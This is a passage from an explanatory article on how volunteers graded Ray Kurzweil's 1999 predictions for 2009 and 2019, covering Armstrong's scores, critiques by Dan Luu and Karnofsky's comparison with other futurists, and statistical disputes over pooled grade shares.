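Armstrong defended the 43% score in *Assessing Kurzweil*, arguing that these were not yes-or-no questions, on which a coin would be right half the time, and that even 30% was much better than chance. He called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator" who was very poor at assessing himself. In the 2014 paper, Armstrong and colleagues call the result impressive because the predictions were often quite specific, and sometimes failed for that reason. Their example is the prediction that people would harvest unused computing power on the internet to create virtual supercomputers with the hardware capacity of a human brain.

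A commenter asked what the chance rate was and how to calculate it. Armstrong, apparently, replied that it was a subjective impression, because the predictions were too varied and ambiguous to establish a base rate. He cited a few that seemed better than the guesses of "a dart throwing chimp", including the one about harvested computing power and another that wars between nations would be rare and most conflicts would be between nations and smaller bands of terrorists. Some of these examples are weaker than others, since wars between nations were already rare for much of the 1990s.

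Another participant objected that chance was the wrong standard, because any adult can beat randomly generated predictions by knowing, for instance, that the Earth will stay in its orbit. Kurzweil should instead be compared with an informed person in 1999. If that person had given each of the 172 statements a probability of coming true, the average would be the score they expected Kurzweil to get. His 43% would be remarkable if that average was 20%, but if it was 45%, he told the informed reader nothing new on balance, although some individual predictions may still have been valuable. Nobody recorded such probabilities in 1999.

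Commenters suggested several substitutes. One was to ask Kurzweil for predictions about 2023, have non-experts mark the ones they agreed with, and compare the scores ten years later. Someone else had read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in high school when it came out, noting in the margins whether each prediction seemed right, and promised to look for the copy. Those notes would have been free of hindsight but would have given only one teenager's view. Other participants replied that agreeing with a prediction is much easier than thinking of it. In 1999 many people were already discussing nanotechnology, so a forecaster only had to decide whether it would arrive. Far fewer would have thought of networked computers in clothing and jewellery, though that prediction turned out badly.

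Comparing Kurzweil with other forecasters of the time would avoid this problem, and might also show which predictions were difficult, because nobody else was making them. During the trial, a reader pointed out that Kurzweil was forecasting his own industry, where products often take more than four years to develop, and suggested comparing his predictions with internal product discussions at companies such as Microsoft and Apple. A commenter under *Assessing Kurzweil* proposed as a control group Joseph McMoneagle, who claimed to foresee the future by "remote viewing", a supposed psychic ability. McMoneagle's 1998 book contained well over a hundred dated predictions, including that in 2008 the average computer would have 128 megabytes of memory and most cancers would be curable. The commenter took remote viewing seriously, but a sceptic could also use the comparison to see how well confident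 guesses score on the same scale. It would still not show how difficult each forecaster's predictions were.

This matters because a forecaster can raise his overall score as much as he likes by adding obvious predictions, even if most of his surprising ones fail. A commenter half-seriously suggested weighting each prediction by its complexity in bits, a unit of information. The reply was that "it will rain in Oxford at some point this year" is very complex by that measure but isn't impressive. A correct prediction is more impressive the less probable it seemed beforehand, so measuring this would again require the missing probabilities.

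Hindsight bias makes it hard to reconstruct what people expected in 1999. One grader listed "China has also emerged as a powerful economic player" among several statements that had seemed obvious but might have been impressive at the time. A commenter insisted that this one was obvious because China was already the world's seventh-largest economy, was growing faster than the six ahead of it, and made much of what people bought. An opponent answered that observers had once been just as confident about Japan, whose growth then stalled, and that many developing countries stop catching up when they reach a middle income. The opponent challenged the commenter, if continued growth was so obvious, to bet $1,000 that China would grow by more than 5% a year over the next decade. The commenter declined to bet on an exact rate and said that the next decade was "another story".

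The same commenter then challenged the opponent to forecast China's 2009 economy using only data available up to 1999. The opponent refused, because anyone trying this in 2013 would already know the answer. The records are also biased, since many web pages from 1999 have disappeared and people who wrongly expected China to stagnate have little reason to cite their old forecasts. The opponent was right about the difficulty, but it meant that neither side could show how likely China's rise had seemed, so it does not make the prediction a bold one.

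The difficulty of a prediction also depends on whose expectations it is compared with. Kurzweil predicted that nanoengineering would not yet be a practical technology in 2009, and the commenter who found China's rise obvious thought this was easy too. But a participant who had shared an office with Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, had the impression that people in 1999 expected something huge from it. Someone replied that enthusiasts did, but professional chemists were sceptical, and Drexler's best-known critic was the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley.

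Another problem is that the predictions are correlated, because many of them depend on the same growth in computing power. The correlation is not perfect, since the speed of individual processors stopped keeping pace with that of supercomputers, but even a weak correlation matters with so many statements. A standard formula for the effective number of independent cases is n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of statements and r is the average correlation between them. If r were only 0.05, the 172 statements would carry about as much information as 18 independent ones, and the margin of error on Kurzweil's underlying success rate would be about three times as wide. This value of r is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the real one. Correlation makes the 43% a weaker guide to how Kurzweil would do with another set of predictions, though it does not bias the figure upward or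 downward.

One grader warned against using the percentage to decide whether to trust Kurzweil more than other forecasters. The graders had to mark trivial statements as true, and this grader knew of no fair way to exclude them, since they might seem trivial only in hindsight. The grader thought the figure should be used only for comparison with Kurzweil's self-grade. That comparison mostly avoids the problem of easy predictions, which raised both scores because Kurzweil graded the same chapter and also gave himself credit for easy qualifications.

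## How later writers repeated, used and disputed the grading

In a 2014 academic journal article, Armstrong and colleagues used the grading in a case study of Kurzweil, one of five on famous AI predictions. They argued that his 42% success rate supported his model of technological progress, but that his self-grade of 86% was a reason to doubt his judgement.

### The model and the forecaster

Armstrong and his co-authors considered a broad and a narrow version of the law of accelerating returns. The broad version is that biological evolution, the history of technology and computing all follow a single exponential law. They tested it by imagining small changes to history. A meteor could have delayed the evolution of life by millions of years, or the ancient Greeks could have started a small industrial revolution, and either would have changed the dates the law is supposed to explain. They concluded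 that the broad version is "almost certainly in error". The narrow version is only that computing power keeps growing exponentially. It passed the same test, because they could think of few ways a technological civilisation could have lasted the past fifty years without such growth.

Citing the volunteers' grades, they then wrote that Kurzweil's performance is "a validation" of his main model, continuing exponential trends in computer technology, and confirms that he has some ability to project how those trends will affect the world. But they added that his self-grade implies he makes poor use of feedback, so people should pay more attention to his model than to his opinions.

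The first half of this does not follow from the 42%. A result supports a model only if it is more likely when the model is true than when it is false, and nobody knows whether someone in 1999 who expected only ordinary progress in computing would have scored any lower. The model also produced only the hardware forecasts. Kurzweil's predictions about classrooms, roads and wars came from his sense of how people would use the hardware. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions depend strongly on his judgement, so it is odd to give the model so much of the credit.

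In a later comment under *Assessing Kurzweil*, one reader recalled grading Kurzweil's predictions for 2010 and finding that he overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software. The reader gave no count. If that is right, Kurzweil was weaker on hardware, where the exponential model applies most directly. Luu writes that when Kurzweil was forecasting ever faster growth in computing, chip engineers already expected performance gains to slow, and that lecturers were teaching this to undergraduates.

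The second half of the argument is stronger, because Kurzweil and the volunteers graded the same chapter. But the self-grade directly shows only that he marks his own work generously, and a person could do that and still forecast well. Luu offers some evidence that people who judge their own predictions well also forecast well. He gave the programmer Steve Yegge about 50% for a set of predictions from 2004, and Yegge responded that people had been "a little too generous". Luu thinks good forecasters improve by criticising themselves in this way. However, he chose his examples of good forecasters from memory, which he admits could bias the comparison.

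The 42% also excludes the harsher grades from Youtopia, which Armstrong and colleagues gave less weight. If all 735 grades were combined, about 39% would be on the true side.

### The predictions for 2019

In 2020 Armstrong organised another grading, this time of the chapter on 2019 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He divided the chapter into 105 statements. Of 46 volunteers, 34 returned grades, and 24 of those judged every statement. They gave 3,078 grades, about 29 per statement, compared with about three in 2012.

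Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did much worse than those for 2009, with about 24% rated true or weakly true, down from 43%. Of the statements they judged, the graders rated 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 50% false, and could not decide on 10%. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* brought the 2019 grading to a wider audience and repeated Armstrong's description of the 2009 result as "roughly evenly divided between right and wrong".

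*Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* covered twenty-year forecasts, which are harder than ten-year ones, and it also used different grading rules. Armstrong told the graders to judge whether each statement was true in 2019, with no two-year grace period. He also asked them to use their intuition where the wording was ambiguous, whereas in 2012 he had told graders to give no benefit of the doubt. Removing the grace period could only lower the score, but letting graders use their intuition may have raised it.

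The graders also had to ignore the COVID-19 pandemic, which had just begun. One reader noticed that two of the failed predictions, that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, had come true within months of the deadline. The technology had been good enough for years, but people had not wanted to use it that way. Kurzweil's statements about what is "common" or "routine" are partly forecasts of people's preferences, which cannot be predicted from a trend in computing power.

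In the new exercise, Armstrong also measured how much the graders disagreed about each statement by calculating the standard deviation of its grades, which is roughly their typical distance from the average. It is 0 if everyone gives the same grade. If half the graders choose 1 (true) and half choose 5 (false), every grade is two steps from the average of 3, and the standard deviation is 2, the maximum. If equal numbers of graders choose each of the five grades, it is 1.4.

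The average over the 105 statements was 0.97, about what it would be if half the graders said "false" and the other half could not decide. If they had picked grades at random in the same overall proportions, the average would have been nearly 1.5. They agreed much more than they would have by chance, but were still often a grade or more apart.

They were unanimous on five statements, all of which they marked false:

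- Phone calls routinely include high-resolution three-dimensional images.
- People can be fooled about whether someone is physically present or projected.
- A fully convincing artificial sense of touch is widely available.
- These technologies are popular for medical examinations and for sex.
- People often prefer them even when a human partner is nearby.

All five depend on virtual reality becoming far better than it did, so they amount to little more than one mistake counted five times.

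The graders disagreed most, with a standard deviation of 1.7, about a statement that computation is everywhere and that students are therefore rarely held back by not having a computer. Armstrong suspected that they understood "everywhere" and "rarely an issue" differently. They disagreed second most, with a standard deviation of 1.6, about the claim that electronic devices had "fully" replaced spinning disks. Armstrong thought this claim was simply false, but said the word "fully" might have contributed to the disagreement.

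The statement with the best average grade, 1.3, was "The existence of the human underclass continues as an issue." Armstrong argued that this prediction wasn't trivial, because many people in 1999 expected utopian changes. He was more impressed by the prediction with the next-best average, 1.4, that people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did.

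The most "cannot decide" grades went to a statement that scientists now fully recognise that the brain has many specialised regions, each with its own wiring. A reader objected that this had been known long before 1999 and that Kurzweil had probably phrased it as news only to lead into the next sentences. Armstrong replied that he had included everything phrased as a prediction without judging whether it was trivial. Some graders may therefore have chosen "cannot decide" because they doubted that a sentence was a prediction at all.

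Some readers thought that Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 had mostly come true by 2019. This could mean that he is always ten years early, in which case his 2019 predictions should come true around 2029, or that he expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does, in which case they should come true around 2039. One reader gave the first explanation a 15% chance of being right and the second 25%. Armstrong expected no such pattern and suggested grading the 2019 predictions again in 2029 and 2039. He also pointed out that many of them will stay true once they come true. Kurzweil's score will therefore tend to rise over time, however poor his timing was.

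### Kurzweil among other futurists

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, used both gradings in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and people often replied that nobody can forecast so far ahead. To test that objection, he asked the consultancy Arb Research to score the non-fiction predictions of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. In an appendix, he rated Kurzweil's record between "mediocre" and "fine", and said the predictions included some notable successes but were too aggressive overall.

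Commenters had asked for this kind of comparison in 2013. Karnofsky leaves out ambiguous predictions and near misses when he calculates the three writers' success rates. The table also shows the rates with those cases counted as failures, and it gives Kurzweil's rate both with undecided grades left out and with them counted as failures.

| Forecaster | Years ahead | Unclear cases left out | Unclear cases counted as failures |
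|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil on 2009 | 10 | 48% | 43% |
| Kurzweil on 2019 | 20 | 27% | 24% |
| Asimov | 30 or more | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 30 or more | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 30 or more | 32% | 28% |

Kurzweil's score at ten years is only slightly better than Asimov's and Clarke's at thirty or more, which would be unimpressive if their predictions were equally hard. Karnofsky admits that there is no clear benchmark for a "fine" score and advises readers to look at the predictions themselves. Arb tried to rate difficulty, from 1 for something already generally known to 5 for something no trend pointed to. On predictions rated 4 or 5, Asimov was right 10 times out of 21 and Heinlein once out of 17, a much wider gap than the one between their overall scores. The scorers had to guess what people used to expect, so hindsight bias may have affected their ratings, but nobody has rated the difficulty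 of Kurzweil's 172 statements at all.

Luu objected that Arb had been too generous, for instance in marking as correct a prediction that something "may well" happen, which he considered unfalsifiable. His more basic complaint was about how Karnofsky used the Kurzweil figures. Karnofsky wrote that 52% of the predictions for 2019 were flatly false, but 52% was the share of grades, not of predictions.

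### Shares of grades and shares of predictions

A pooled share is the percentage of all grades, across all graders and statements, that fall in one category. Luu called this kind of figure "a nonsensical number" that does not show how many predictions came true.

Suppose three graders judge every statement, and each statement receives one 1 ("true"), one 3 ("undecidable") and one 5 ("false"). A third of the grades are "true", yet the graders as a group don't consider any statement true. If the graders instead all agreed, and called a third of the statements true, a third undecidable and a third false, the pooled shares would be the same.

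Luu averaged the grades for each statement in the 2020 data. Only 3 of the 105 averaged below 1.5, the range that rounds to "true". He therefore argued that Karnofsky had turned an accuracy of perhaps 3% into 12%.

A LessWrong member who recounted the data also found 3, but got higher counts with other rules. Eight statements had an average grade below 2. Six had a median grade of "true", which means that at least half the graders chose it. "True" was the most common grade for 14 statements, or 13%, which is close to the pooled share of 12% that Luu had criticised.

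The same member objected that requiring an average below 1.5 gives too much power to outliers, who may have read a statement differently or got their facts wrong. If 25 of the 29 graders call a statement true and the other four call it false, the average is 1.55 and the statement misses the cutoff. The cutoff for failures, an average of at least 4.5, is just as strict. Luu found that 32 statements, or 30%, met it, although half of all grades were "false". Two-thirds of the statements fall between the two cutoffs, so his 3% does not mean that the other 97% failed.

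Luu would count those as false too, since he holds that anything less than "true" is false when read as written. The reply was that some errors are much worse than others. Someone in 1960 who predicted an unlikely event for 2010 was technically wrong if it happened in 2011, but did far better than someone who predicted an event for 1965 that still hasn't happened. Kurzweil had defended his "essentially correct" category in much the same way.

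The point about aggregation also applies to the 2012 grading, including the 2014 paper in which Armstrong and colleagues call the 42% a "correct prediction rate". If each statement had exactly three graders, a true-side share of 43% could mean, at one extreme, that a majority accepted only 14% of the statements, with all three graders accepting those and one accepting each of the others. At the other extreme, a majority could have accepted 64%, with two graders accepting each of those and none accepting the rest. The pooled share therefore shows little about individual predictions. It is better understood as the chance that a randomly chosen grader would accept a randomly chosen statement.

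Luu's further complaint that people skipped whichever questions they liked applies much less to 2012, when the graders almost always kept to their random orders. Even in 2020, leaving out the four graders with gaps in their lists did not change the percentages. Luu also counts eight graders and 506 grades in the 2012 data, where Armstrong reported nine and 531, and he credits Armstrong with the complete set of 172 grades that Olivia Schaefer supplied. He is right, though, that three grades per statement are too few to judge any single statement reliably.

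Luu also distrusted the graders because they came largely from LessWrong, where he said readers often upvote obviously wrong comments. His example was a comment on why few cars have six doors. Forum members tracked it down and found that it had five votes and was arguably right. A stronger objection is that neither of Armstrong's gradings had a procedure for catching factual mistakes. Arb, by contrast, reviewed its contractors' work and offered the public $5 for each spreadsheet cell that needed correcting.

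### 7% and 86%

Luu's figure for Kurzweil, 7%, comes from a different list. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had praised his "stunning 86% accuracy rate" and cited Wikipedia's list of his predictions. Diamandis said the 147 predictions behind the 86% were made since the 1990s, although they all come from one book's forecasts for 2009. Luu retrieved the Wikipedia list as it stood at the time and judged 4 of 59 predictions correct, or 7 of 62 if some doubtful cases are included. The list covers several books and decades, starting with a voice-activated typewriter due by 1985, and Luu gave no credit for near misses. His 7% is a fair test of the source Diamandis cited, but it can't be used to correct the volunteers' 43%, because he graded different predictions by a stricter standard.

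Luu also rejected the defence that a low score is respectable for someone who makes bold predictions. That would be true if some of the bold ones had succeeded, but Kurzweil's successes on the list were mostly safe predictions, such as that there would be no giant economic collapse, and that cochlear implants, which restore some hearing to deaf people, would be in wide use by 2019. Luu accepted the prediction about implants because their use had grown steadily. The 2020 graders were divided on a similar statement: their most common grade was "true", but many chose "weakly false" or "false", and the average was about 2.5. They may have disagreed about what "very effective" and "widely used" meant, or not have looked up the numbers.

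Adam Becker repeats the 86% figure in "Machines of Loving Grace", a chapter of his book *More Everything Forever* (2025). He identifies it as Kurzweil's own figure and adds that some independent estimates have been much lower. Becker is highly critical of Kurzweil but credits him with some accurate forecasts, including one from 1999 that drones would be "commonplace" in military conflicts by 2009. Kurzweil actually wrote that they would dominate warfare, which is much harder to mark as true than Becker's milder version.
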